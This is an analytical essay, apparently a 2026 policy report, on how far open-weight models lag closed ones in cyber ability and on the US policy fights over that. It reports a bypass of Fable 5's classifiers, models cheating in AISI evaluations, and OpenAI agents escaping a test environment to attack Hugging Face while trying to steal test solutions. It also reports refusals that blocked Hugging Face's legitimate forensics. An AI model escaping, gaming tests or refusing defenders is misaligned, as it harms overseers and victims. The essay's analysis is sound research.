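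Lambert's essay somewhat weakens his own side's argument about the capability lag. He calls a delay of 6 to 18 months a good balance between safety and openness, and expects the best open models to fall further behind in general ability. But he is "far more optimistic" about open models keeping up in coding, since developers can learn from public code on sites such as GitHub, and he guesses that most cyber skill comes from coding. If so, the general gap could widen without giving defenders any more time. Strait's estimate of five to seven months is near the bottom of Lambert's range.

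Lambert is more persuasive about what to do. Only about 50 organisations had access to Mythos Preview, so everyone else had to rely on one company's account of the danger. Open models close to that level would let more people check that account and harden their own software. A national ban on open models also wouldn't stop the releases that worry people most, because the largest open-weight models come from Chinese laboratories. These are good objections to a general ban, but they don't show that software will be repaired in time, which Lambert himself says needs study. The April evidence supports the narrower conclusion that a developer with an open-weight model at Mythos level should hold it back while maintainers fix the most important software.

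### The executive order of 2 June

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June. According to a summary by the House Republican Policy Committee (2026), the order responds to concern that advanced models can find unknown vulnerabilities by themselves, write working exploits and carry out complex operations with little human help. Much of the official text, the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), is about defence. For example, it directs agencies to set up a clearinghouse to coordinate the search for software flaws and the distribution of patches, and to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get access to cybersecurity tools.

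Section 3 deals with new models. It gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the cybersecurity agency CISA 60 days to develop a classified benchmarking process for "advanced cyber capabilities". The director of the NSA decides, in consultation with other officials, which models pass the threshold and count as "covered frontier models". The agencies also had to design a voluntary framework with three parts:

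- A developer can ask the government whether a model it is still working on would be covered.
- It can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners.
- It can work with the government to choose the partners who get early access.

The order does not mention biology. It would not cover a model that could help a novice make a pathogen but was mediocre at hacking. Executive Order 14110 of 2023, by contrast, had listed help with biological and other weapons first and cyber second. The new order gave cyber a federal threshold of its own, but the omission of biology doesn't prove that the administration had stopped worrying about it, because the order is only about cybersecurity.

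The order doesn't mention open-weight models either. Its definition depends on what a model can do, not on how the developer distributes it, so it could cover an open-weight model. But under section 3(c), the section can't be read to authorize mandatory licensing or preclearance of the "development, publication, release, or distribution" of models. An American developer could complete the review, learn that its model was covered, and still publish the weights the next day. Chinese developers have little reason to take part in the review.

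The threshold is classified, so nobody outside the government can say exactly where it lies. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) notes that the classification gives officials some discretion to widen or narrow the review without telling the public.

### The Commerce Department's order of 12 June

Ten days later the government used much stronger powers. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes two versions of a new model that the company had released on 9 June. The public got Claude Fable 5, which came with classifiers, smaller AI systems that detect and block dangerous cyber requests. Trusted Glasswing partners got Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards. Anyone who fully bypassed Fable 5's safeguards would therefore have the abilities of Mythos 5.

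Late on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary. The letter required a licence before any foreign national, in any country, could use either model. This included Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone.

The Commerce Department did not publish the letter. It has often sent such letters privately to companies that export chips to China, usually over a link to weapons of mass destruction, as Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* explains. Lutnick instead cited a power to place interim controls on emerging technologies, and an unacceptable risk that military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia would get the models, according to *Commerce Department Extends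 Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) by the law firm Mayer Brown. The firm considers that risk plausible given the models' reported abilities, but says requiring a licence for every foreigner in the world on that basis is unprecedented. The department had also maintained for years that using software remotely does not count as an export. A Fable 5 customer with employees in Canada sued.

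Lutnick acted after officials learned that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards, and the two sides describe the finding very differently. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* reports that Amazon and five other companies had unlocked the full cyber abilities of the more advanced model. Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the method amounted to asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws, and had turned up only minor, already known vulnerabilities.

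Anthropic later reported that several less capable models could find the same vulnerabilities, and that all eight it tested could reproduce the one exploit. One of them was Kimi K2.7, from Moonshot's open-weight series. If that is correct, anyone could already download a model that did what the Amazon report described, and the marginal risk of this bypass was close to zero. But Anthropic wanted its product back. Its tests also covered only the evidence it had seen, so they can't rule out the broader bypass that Fox Business described. Some people suspected that the administration was singling Anthropic out, because the Department of War had designated it a supply chain risk in February.

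On 26 June Lutnick exempted a set of trusted US organisations that wanted to use Mythos 5. He withdrew the controls on both models on 30 June, citing the "diversion risks now presented", and customers could use Fable 5 again the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a classifier that it says blocks the Amazon technique more than 99 per cent of the time. It had also promised the government earlier access to new models and prompt warning of serious bypasses. The new classifier also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary coding, which CyberScoop expected to make Fable 5 even harder to use for defence.

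The government could resolve the matter in 18 days because Anthropic still controlled the model. If the weights had been published, even a willing developer could not have complied.

### Did GLM-5.2 make the order futile?

The Chinese developer Z.ai began rolling out its open-weight model GLM-5.2 on 13 June, the day after the order, according to *Chinese Z.ai's latest model tops AI ranking charts* in Tom's Hardware. The weights followed around 16 June, when Z.ai created the download page, according to SemiAnalysis. The newsletter China AI Dispatch concluded that an order meant to deny foreigners the best American model had made a free Chinese download the best model they could use.

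This exaggerates what foreigners lost. The order covered only Fable 5 and Mythos 5, so Anthropic's other models, including Claude Opus 4.8, stayed online. *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, cites a test of office work on which GLM-5.2 came third, behind Fable 5 and Opus 4.8. Still, the article's point that American restrictions make open-weight models more attractive is reasonable. A Canadian company that lost Fable 5 without warning on a Friday evening might well prefer an open-weight model, which no government can switch off.

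Downloading GLM-5.2 also would not have given a Chinese or Russian agency the abilities of Mythos 5, which Lutnick wanted to keep from foreign intelligence services. In AISI's cyber tests, GLM-5.2 performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, which are weaker than Mythos Preview.

Anthropic's finding about Kimi K2.7, which was already available, is a stronger objection to the order. If Lutnick was worried about what the Amazon researchers had demonstrated, the order was pointless even before Z.ai released anything. If he was worried that a better bypass would expose everything Mythos 5 could do, the order may have given defenders some time, though probably no more than the few months open models take to catch up. Defenders would have had to use that time to repair software, and for the first two weeks the order also denied them Mythos 5.

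## How far open-weight models lag on cyber tests

By the end of 2025, AISI had estimated how far open-weight models trailed closed ones in general ability, but not in hacking. In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reported that the best open-weight models did about as well on cyber tests as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Arguments about whether defenders will have time to fix their software depend on an estimate of this lag.

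### How AISI measured the lag

AISI tested Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro, two open-weight models that looked likely to lead the field in cyber when they came out. It compared their results on narrow cyber tasks and cyber ranges with those of closed models.

It used 70 narrow tasks from its full set of 96, because it had older results for those 70. They cover skills such as finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, reverse engineering, web exploitation and cryptography, at four levels of difficulty:

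- 18 tasks suit a technical person who knows little about security, such as a data analyst.
- 25 suit an apprentice with one to three years' experience.
- 19 suit a practitioner with three to ten years' experience.
- 8 suit an expert with more than ten.

Each model made five attempts at each task and could use up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. AISI then averaged the success rates.

On the cyber ranges, AISI measured how far each model got through a long attack. One range, The Last Ones, is a 32-step attack on a simulated company. Mythos Preview had been the first model to finish it. Each model made ten runs of up to 100 million tokens each on this range.

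AISI calculated the lag from these scores by finding the leading closed model that had performed about as well as the open one and counting the months between their releases. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, matched Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex on the narrow tasks. Both came out in February, so its lag was four months. It matched them at all four difficulty levels, which makes it less likely that good results on many easy tasks hid a weakness on the hard ones.

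| Open-weight model | Test | Closed model for comparison | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | Narrow tasks | Matched Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | The Last Ones | Matched Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | Just under 7 months |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro (April 2026) | Narrow tasks | Matched Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | The Last Ones | Fell below Claude Sonnet 4.5 (September 2025) | At least 7 months |

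AISI doesn't give a lag for V4-Pro on the range, but the comparison with Sonnet 4.5 implies one. Sonnet 4.5 was not among the best closed models at cyber tasks even when it was new, so the leaders must have passed V4-Pro's level at least seven months before V4-Pro came out. The headline figure of four to seven months therefore fits GLM-5.2 better than V4-Pro.

AISI had run similar tests internally on open-weight models from January to September 2025 and found a lag of 6 to 10 months. The lag has clearly shrunk on the narrow tasks, where both new models were less than six months behind. The evidence for a shorter lag is weaker on the cyber range, where GLM-5.2's lag of nearly seven months is within the span found in 2025.

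Release dates also add some noise to the measured lag. If Z.ai had waited until August to release the same weights, GLM-5.2's lag on the narrow tasks would have been six months instead of four.

### A second estimate from CAISI

CAISI reached a similar answer by another route. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), which it completed on 8 July, also put the model's cyber ability level with that of Opus 4.6. CAISI used different tests and a statistical method from psychology, item response theory. It assumes that each model has some level of ability θ and each task some difficulty δ, and that the chance *p* that the model solves the task is

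p = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ − δ)))

CAISI fits θ and δ to all its results, which lets it compare models that have not taken exactly the same tests. On its published scale, 400 more points of ability multiply the odds of success by ten. If one model solves a task half the time, a model 400 points better should solve it about 91 per cent of the time.

The model was about six months behind in general ability, where CAISI matched it to GPT-5.2, but only four months behind in cyber. This fits Nathan Lambert's guess in April that open models would keep up better in coding, and therefore in hacking, than in everything else.

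GLM-5.2 did much worse than Opus 4.6 on a private CAISI software test in which a model must rewrite a program in another programming language. A developer can't train on a test it has never seen, so the result suggests that public benchmarks may slightly overstate GLM-5.2's ability. AISI and CAISI might have found a longer lag if all their cyber tests had been private and new.

### Short tasks and long attacks

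Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reported that two security companies, Graphistry and Semgrep, had found the open-weight GLM-5.2 on par with leading US models at investigating incidents and discovering vulnerabilities. The models may have tied because the tests were too easy to separate them, so these results don't refute AISI's. But they fit a pattern in which open-weight models come closest to closed ones on short, self-contained tasks.

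On The Last Ones, GLM-5.2 reached step 7 with slightly fewer tokens than any other model, kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11, and then stalled. AISI could not tell whether the model lacked the hacking skill for the next step or the ability to sustain a long plan.

Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, favoured a version of the second explanation in his newsletter, Import AI (2026). He thinks open-weight models can look very strong but sometimes generalise less well than proprietary ones. Anthropic sells proprietary models, but the security firm Irregular found something similar. Its *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* placed GLM-5.2 in roughly the same class as GPT-5.2, Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, though less reliable. The model solved none of the challenges in CyScenarioBench, a set of multi-stage attacks, and often completed the early stages before going off track.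 OpenAI's researchers had blamed the same weakness for the poor cyber scores of gpt-oss in 2025.

The lag gives little protection against an attacker who divides the work into short jobs, as the operators of GTG-1002 did with Claude. It is a much bigger obstacle for someone who wants a model to run a whole intrusion by itself.

### What the tests cost

The open-weight models were also cheaper to run. At developers' advertised prices, a 100-million-token run on The Last Ones cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro. On the narrow tasks that Opus 4.6 and GLM-5.2 both solved every time, Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task and GLM-5.2 cost $6.12. On those that Opus 4.5 and V4-Pro both solved every time, Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task and V4-Pro cost 28 cents. AISI used other companies to host the open models, so it may have paid different amounts.

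Even the Opus runs cost far less than the $2,500 or more that 100 million tokens would cost at Mythos Preview's list prices. Opus is a cheaper model, and providers usually give a large discount on text that a model rereads, which probably makes up most of a long run. That discount would probably also make an attack with Mythos Preview much cheaper than its list prices imply.

An attacker could run V4-Pro about 70 times for the price of one Opus run. The extra attempts are a real advantage on tasks V4-Pro can sometimes solve, but they are not much use if there is a step it never gets past.

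### From a lag to a preparation window

The preparation window for a capability is the time between when defenders can first use a closed model with that capability and when anyone can download an open-weight model with it. AISI concluded from its results that this window was short.

AISI computes the lag by looking back from a new open-weight model to the closed model it matches. Defenders want to know the window, which is how long an open-weight model will take to match today's best closed model. The two figures can differ a lot, and they are the same only if progress is steady.

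Suppose closed models improve by one point a month and open models follow four months behind. In April, a new closed model scores an extra ten points. An open model released in June still matches the closed model of February, so its lag is still four months. But if open models keep improving by one point a month, they will need another year to match the April model. Defenders would then have 14 months instead of four, or much less if whatever caused the jump were easy to copy.

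As of July 2026, GLM-5.2 had not matched Mythos Preview or GPT-5.5, which had both made some of the largest jumps AISI had ever seen in April. AISI wrote that it could not predict from its results whether open-weight models would repeat those jumps.

The window also opened earlier for the 50 or so organisations with access to Mythos Preview, which could start work in April. A small software company without access had to wait or use a weaker model.

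AISI's figures have several weaknesses. The ranges still had no active defenders, and AISI gave them less weight than the narrow tasks because there were so few. AISI thought it had slightly underestimated the open-weight models because it had made no special effort to draw out their best performance. Its limit of 2.5 million tokens was low, but AISI found the same matches when it ran all 96 tasks with 50 million tokens each. Safeguards barely interfered with the tests. AISI also reported in July that it had found models cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations, which could have made the measured lag too long or too short.

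### Kimi K3 and ExploitBench

On 16 July the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3 through its own service and promised the weights by the 27th. The release was the first chance to see whether an open-weight model would catch up with the April jump. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, almost three times as many as the largest open-weight models Lambert had described in April, but it uses only 104 billion of them at a time. UK AISI and CAISI tested it together and published preliminary results on 23 July, before the weights were due (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026).

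They used ExploitBench, a public benchmark from Carnegie Mellon University. It has 41 vulnerabilities, all from after 2023, in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs the code in web pages. The model gets a vulnerable copy of V8 and the patch that fixes the flaw, and has to build the most powerful exploit it can. It can score up to 16 points on each task. Reaching the flawed code and making the program crash earns a few points. A better exploit can read and write memory at will or take control of what the program does next. The best kind achieves arbitrary code execution, meaning the attacker can run any code they like.

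ExploitBench gives the model both the flaw and the patch, so it doesn't test whether the model can find flaws. The model's position is closer to that of an attacker on the day a company publishes a fix, who can study the patch and then attack everyone who hasn't installed it. This makes ExploitBench a good test of the argument that patches come too late.

Kimi K3 scored 32.2 per cent and GLM-5.2 scored 24.4, while the leading US models averaged 76.2, according to the exact figures in The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. The US models achieved arbitrary code execution on an average of 20 of the 41 tasks. Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2 never did. CAISI's report on GLM-5.2 from earlier in July has scores for some individual US models, which help to place the new one:

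| Model | Weights | ExploitBench score (%) | Tested by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading US models (average) | Closed | 76.2 | UK AISI / CAISI |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Closed | 57.2 | CAISI |
| GPT-5.5 | Closed | 40.7 | CAISI |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Closed | 38.1 | CAISI |
| Kimi K3 | Open | 32.2 | UK AISI / CAISI |
| GLM-5.2 | Open | 24.4 | UK AISI / CAISI |
| GLM-5.2 | Open | 21.4 | CAISI |

On The Last Ones, Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 steps, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the leading US models. It finished the whole attack in one of its ten attempts. Four publicly released closed models had also finished it, the best of them in six or seven of ten attempts. Kimi K3's single success shows that it can take over a small, weakly defended network, but gives only a very rough idea of how often it would.

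These results make open-weight models look much further behind than four to seven months. That is partly because the institutes compared Kimi K3 with the best models available in July rather than with an older model that it matched. On The Last Ones, Opus 4.6 averaged 16 steps in AISI's April tests, close to Kimi K3's 17. Opus 4.6 came out in February and Kimi K3 in July, so the lag was about five months, shorter than GLM-5.2's. The gap in scores was large because the best closed models improved so much between February and July.

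The measured lag also depends on the choice of test. The institutes could run only a few evaluations because of how Moonshot hosted Kimi K3, so their overall estimate of its cyber ability rests on ExploitBench alone and has a wide margin of error. ExploitBench gives a lot of credit for the difficult final stages of an exploit, where Kimi K3 was weakest. The institutes also switched off the US companies' system-level safeguards, so those models' scores reflect more capability than an ordinary customer could get from them.

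The Decoder suggests distillation as another reason. The White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, had accused Moonshot of training Kimi K3 on the outputs of Anthropic's Fable. Anthropic's classifiers block advanced hacking requests, so those outputs would contain few good exploits, and a model trained on them might be good at most things but poor at exploits. If that were the main obstacle, classifiers on closed models would also slow open-weight models' progress on exploits, and defenders would have more time. But nobody has shown that this happened, and Kimi K3 did better than GLM-5.2 on both tests.

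Irregular then ran Kimi K3 on its own machines and reported in *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* that it was the first open-weight model the company had tested to solve a CyScenarioBench challenge. At the end of 2025, every publicly evaluated model had scored zero on that benchmark. Closed models began to solve its challenges in early 2026, roughly half a year before Kimi K3 did. Kimi K3 solved nothing in FrontierCyber, which requires open-ended research on real software. Irregular thought that the model knew enough about security and that the remaining gap was mostly in reliability over long operations.

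### GLM-5.3 catches up with Mythos Preview on one test

Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in August. In September, Anthropic's *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) compared it with Mythos Preview. On ExploitBench, GLM-5.3 built a complete exploit in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56 (Kumari, *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*, 2026). The difference could easily be due to chance.

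Anthropic has a commercial interest in warning people about a free competitor, but government testers found much the same. Japan's AI Safety Institute gave GLM-5.3 an average of 8.34 points out of 16, or 52 per cent, and confirmed arbitrary code execution on 7 of the 41 tasks, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026). CAISI counted the best of three attempts at each task and got about 9.8 points, or 61 per cent. Mythos Preview had scored 57 per cent in CAISI's tests, so the lead it opened in April lasted less than five months on this benchmark.

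In the Japanese institute's first run, GLM-5.3 scored 0.61 points out of 16, well below the 2.80 the institute had measured for GLM-5.2. The testers read the logs and found that GLM-5.3 had submitted nothing for marking on 32 of the 41 tasks. They then changed three settings that governed how the testing software handled the model's reasoning, such as whether it sent earlier reasoning back to the model at each turn. GLM-5.3's score rose to 8.34, while GLM-5.2 gained only about half a point from the same changes.

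Nobody had trained the model further or given it better hacking tools between the two runs. A low score is therefore only weak evidence that a model is safe. AISI's admission that it had done little to optimise the open-weight models also looks more important than it did in July, since even a small setup mistake can affect a score more than several months of progress.

High scores can also mislead. The flaws in ExploitBench are public, and GLM-5.3 may have seen analyses of them, or even working exploits, during training. The tests also run V8 without the "sandbox" that stops an attacker who controls V8 from taking over the rest of the computer. When Irregular tested whether GLM-5.3 could find flaws in open-source code, the model used code it remembered in roughly 80 per cent of the successful runs the company examined, according to Qazinform's *Chinese AI model raises cybersecurity concerns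 in new tests*. It is unclear how many of those flaws the model would have found if it had never seen the code.

GLM-5.3 was still well behind closed models on longer attacks. It completed 3 of the 13 CyScenarioBench scenarios that Irregular gave it, a record for an open-weight model, while leading closed models had completed 9 of 10 and 12 of 12 in separate tests. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, by Barry at Epoch AI, ranked GLM-5.3 first among open-weight models on Epoch's index of cyber ability, at a level closed models had reached six to seven months earlier. By July, the best closed models had already surpassed Mythos Preview, achieving arbitrary code execution on about 20 of the 41 ExploitBench tasks.

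### Biology has no comparable measurement

The safety nonprofit SaferAI tested GLM-5.2 on cyber and biology and found it only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 in both, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. The article gives no scores and doesn't separate the lag by field, so readers can't tell whether open-weight models are closer to the frontier in hacking or in biology.

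The cyber estimate is also uncertain. SaferAI could not finish the cyber benchmark on Opus 4.7 because the model refused too many of the tasks. GPT-5.5 was only about two months old when GLM-5.2 came out, so an estimate of "a few months behind" GPT-5.5 must be partly a guess about when an open-weight model will catch up.

The government institutes' tests don't measure how far open-weight models lag in biology. AISI tested only cyber for its study and warned readers not to draw conclusions about other capabilities. CAISI put sensitive biological questions to GLM-5.2, but it recorded whether the model answered and in how much detail, not whether the answers were right. CAISI's general science tests don't help much either. On the graduate-level questions in GPQA, GLM-5.2 scored 91.4 per cent and Mythos Preview scored 92.9, but all five models in CAISI's table scored above 90, so the test barely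 distinguishes between them.

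## The July 2026 letter and the dispute over who gains from access

Within days of Kimi K3's release on 16 July 2026, officials in Washington were discussing whether to ban Chinese models. Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026) reported on 20 July that parts of the Trump administration had tried to ban them before and that Kimi K3 had revived their efforts.

On 24 July Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and 22 other companies and groups published *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter against restrictions on open-weight models. They argued, among other things, that defenders need these models to keep up with attackers. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, replied three days later that he also opposed a ban but doubted that wide access favours defenders.

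### What Washington was considering

The options included sanctions, a trade blacklist for Chinese makers of open models, and a ban on US cloud companies doing business with them, according to New York Times reporting that The Decoder summarised. Tom's Hardware's *Trump administration reportedly reviving push to ban Chinese AI models* gave cybersecurity as the reason for the renewed push.

"Cybersecurity" covered two worries here. The first is that a Chinese model might be unsafe for the company that uses it. According to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), the administration had considered in 2025 letting US companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed the models' security and accepted liability for breaches. The second worry is that attackers will use the model against somebody else. Banning American companies from using Chinese models addresses the first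 worry but does almost nothing about the second, which is the one that matters to the case against open weights. Officials also had a commercial complaint about the alleged distillation of Anthropic's Fable.

An analysis from CFR, a foreign-policy think tank, noted that the discussion in Washington was about Chinese models, most of which were open-weight, and that nobody was pushing to ban open-weight models as such. This was little comfort to people who relied on open weights, because the strongest ones came from China. On the day of the letter, *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (Uren, 2026) reported that the Chinese government was apparently also considering export restrictions on the country's AI technology, including open-weight models.

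The first signatories also included IBM, Palantir, Mistral, Hugging Face and the Linux Foundation. The three most prominent developers of closed models, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, were missing (Constantin, 2026, *Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta back open AI. OpenAI didn't*). OpenAI and Google signed over the following weekend. A later copy of the letter on Microsoft's website lists more than 200 organisations, including Amazon, the security companies CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, and Nathan Lambert's Interconnects, but not Anthropic.

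### The letter's case for defenders

Most of the letter is about economics. The signatories say that open weights make AI cheaper, increase competition and stop customers from getting locked into one provider. They concede that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", because the developer loses control of a released model and modified versions are hard to trace. But the only attackers they mention are cyberattackers, and they don't discuss biology.

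Their security argument starts from the premise that attackers use advanced AI, and by July there was good evidence for this. GTG-1002 had used Claude in 2025. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) reported that in June the leaders of the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the US, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, warned that AI was only months from dramatically accelerating cyber threats. However, the premise treats attackers' access to AI as fixed, when each release of weights can increase it, especially for groups with no other way to get a capable model.

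The signatories then argue that defenders need models of comparable capability to detect, simulate and respond to attacks. This is hard to dispute, since a security team can't easily prepare for an attack it can't reproduce. But a developer can also give defenders access through a closed model, as Anthropic did with Project Glasswing. To justify open weights, the signatories need to show that closed access will be too narrow or too unreliable. They could have pointed out that only about 50 organisations had Mythos Preview in April, and that the Commerce Department's order in June cut off Mythos 5 for trusted partners too.

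The last step in the signatories' argument is that openness lets many teams find and repair vulnerabilities. They compare this to open-source software, where they say transparency has proved more secure than secrecy. The comparison is reasonable for the software that a model examines, because more people with better tools will find more bugs, but it is much weaker for the model itself. People who run an open-source web server want fixes for its flaws, whereas the people most likely to misuse an open-weight model have no reason to install a safeguard that a researcher develops for it.

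The letter also asks for protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms". That would guard against another false alarm like the one over GPT-2. But the evidence of harm may appear only after a model's release, a problem NTIA had raised in 2024.

### Amodei's reply

Anthropic published Amodei's reply on 27 July. Some people had accused the company of wanting a ban to protect its business, and he wrote that it had "never advocated for a ban on open-weights models". He called models without dangerous capabilities a public good.

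Amodei's main fear is that an authoritarian government will build more powerful AI than the United States and use it for military superiority or repression. He argued that open weights are irrelevant to this because the most dangerous model may be one a government trains in secret. He also worries, though less, that people will use powerful models for cyber or biological attacks, or that the models will have serious alignment problems, meaning they pursue aims their developers did not intend. He thinks open-weight models may be riskier than closed ones on both counts, since nobody can monitor or recall them. But he opposed banning American businesses from using them because "bad actors are unlikely to be legitimate US businesses".

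He proposed three measures instead: keeping advanced chips and chipmaking equipment out of China, cracking down on industrial-scale distillation, and requiring safety tests for all sufficiently capable models before release. The tests would cover cyber, biological and alignment risks in both open and closed models. Less capable models, such as those from startups and universities, would be exempt.

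Amodei didn't say what should happen to a model that fails. A developer of a closed model can add better filters and try again. With an open-weight model, testers must decide whether to test it as released or after removing its safeguards, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. If they remove the safeguards, an open-weight model as capable as Mythos Preview might fail where an equally capable closed model passes. So a mandatory test could stop some open releases if failing it had consequences, even though Amodei rejects a ban on open weights as a category. He thinks whether a release is stopped should depend on the test results, and mentions research by Anthropic and AE Studio on training methods that might make open-weight models safer.

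Testing also has to reach Chinese developers. Just Security's *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models* proposes requiring models to pass tests for cyber, bioweapon and loss-of-control risks before companies can sell them in the United States. This would give Moonshot a reason to cooperate, but an attacker could still download a model that failed, which was Amodei's objection to a ban. He accepts that effective testing would have to be global and include China.

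### Why Amodei's example was biology

Amodei agreed with the signatories about access, competition and customers' control. He disagreed that open-weight models necessarily make safeguards easier to develop and that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers, and he thought the opposite was at least as likely.

His example was a pandemic. He worries that sufficiently capable models may let people quickly weaponise dangerous viruses with widely available materials, while defence takes years even in the best case. He cited Operation Warp Speed, the American programme that accelerated Covid-19 vaccine development.

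Amodei listed both cyber and biological attacks as dangers, but he used only biology to explain why defenders might lose, which is odd in a reply to a letter about cyberattacks. He could have argued that cyber risk was a sufficient reason to restrict open weights, because Anthropic had written in April that defending the world's infrastructure against models like Mythos Preview might take years. He also chose biology when he discussed China, giving the prevention of AI-enabled biological weapons as an example of possible cooperation.

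Biology is probably the clearer case for restricting open weights. Project Glasswing is based on the assumption that defenders with a strong model and a head start can repair a lot of software, so Anthropic can hardly claim that capable models always leave cyber defenders worse off. It can still argue that defenders need time, which supports delaying a release. The case for never publishing the weights is much stronger if there is no adequate defence against an engineered virus for years.

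Amodei's example suggests that in July 2026 Anthropic still relied on biology to answer the strongest argument for openness. But one example in a blog post is weak evidence of how he ranks biology against cyber, and Anthropic had withheld Mythos Preview largely because of cyber. Amodei presented the pandemic scenario as a worry, without new evidence, and said that testing should settle the question. The signatories had no answer to the scenario because they discussed only cyber, the danger against which open models are most obviously useful.

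### What happened at Hugging Face

The signatories' best evidence was a break-in two weeks earlier at Hugging Face, which runs the most popular website for sharing open-weight models. The company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, describes how an autonomous AI agent broke into part of its systems. A malicious dataset exploited two flaws in the software that processes uploads, which let the attacker run code on one of the company's machines. The attacker then gained higher privileges, collected credentials and spread to several internal clusters of machines over a weekend.

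The company's monitoring system, which uses language models to sort security alerts, detected the intrusion. Staff wanted AI agents to go through a log of more than 17,000 events to find out what the attacker had done. They first tried leading closed models through the developers' commercial services. The work required submitting real attack commands and exploit code, which the providers' safeguards blocked because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker.

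The team switched to GLM-5.2, which it ran on its own machines. Hugging Face says the analysis took hours instead of the usual days. Running the model locally also kept the attacker's data and the stolen credentials inside the company. Hugging Face concluded that defenders should have a capable model ready on their own infrastructure before an incident, but wrote that this was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models".

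On 21 July OpenAI revealed that its own models had carried out the attack. During a test of their ability to exploit vulnerabilities, they had escaped from the test environment through an unknown flaw in Artifactory, a program for managing software packages. Hugging Face concluded in its second report that the agent was trying to cheat by stealing the test's solutions (quoted in Schneier, 2026, *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*). According to *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026), Hugging Face also named Anthropic's Opus and Fable in that report as the models that had refused to help with the investigation.

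Fable 5 had returned to customers on 1 July with its new, stricter classifier, eight days before the intrusion began. Hugging Face hasn't said whether this classifier caused any of the refusals, and the classifier can't explain Opus's refusals if it ran only on Fable. But the timing makes it plausible that a classifier meant to keep attackers from using the model for hacking also blocked Hugging Face's requests while it was under attack.

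### How much one case can prove

The Hugging Face case shows that safeguards on closed models can block legitimate defenders when they need help most, and that an open-weight model can be good enough to use instead. Before July, this was mostly a prediction. David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, cited another case in which Kimi K3 fixed 15 critical security bugs after OpenAI's and Anthropic's models refused, but according to SiliconANGLE (2026), this was one developer's claim.

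Some accounts overstate GLM-5.2's role. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026) wrote that Hugging Face used it to detect and respond to the breach. In its own disclosure, the company credits GLM-5.2 only with the forensic analysis and does not name the model that raised the alarm. Hugging Face stopped the attack by fixing the flaws, rebuilding machines and replacing credentials. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* similarly emphasised ordinary measures, such as giving each automated account as few privileges as possible and using short-lived credentials.

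The case doesn't show that open weights are necessary, because a closed developer could verify security teams in advance and give them a model that refuses less. The law firm Mishcon de Reya favours such an arrangement in *Examining Anthropic’s proposals for regulating open AI models* (2026), although it also thinks the incident counts against a "walled garden". It argues that the attacker's operator had switched off the restrictions that hampered the victim, so limiting the victim's tools made nobody safer. That is a good objection to clumsy refusals, but it doesn't establish that publishing weights is safe, and the firm accepts that withholding them makes attacks harder for less capable attackers. Verified access would also have left Hugging Face sending its attacker's data and its own credentials to an outside company, which it had good reason to avoid.

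The case also can't show whether open weights help defenders more than attackers. The defender used an open-weight model, GLM-5.2, but the attack came mainly from a closed one, which OpenAI describes as a highly capable, internal-only research model. The case therefore shows a benefit of GLM-5.2 but couldn't have shown its harms. GLM-5.2, whose cyber ability was roughly that of Claude Opus 4.6, was good enough for the defender's work. That supports keeping models at its level available, but doesn't show that defenders need downloadable models as good at building exploits as Mythos Preview.

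### Does defence scale better than attack?

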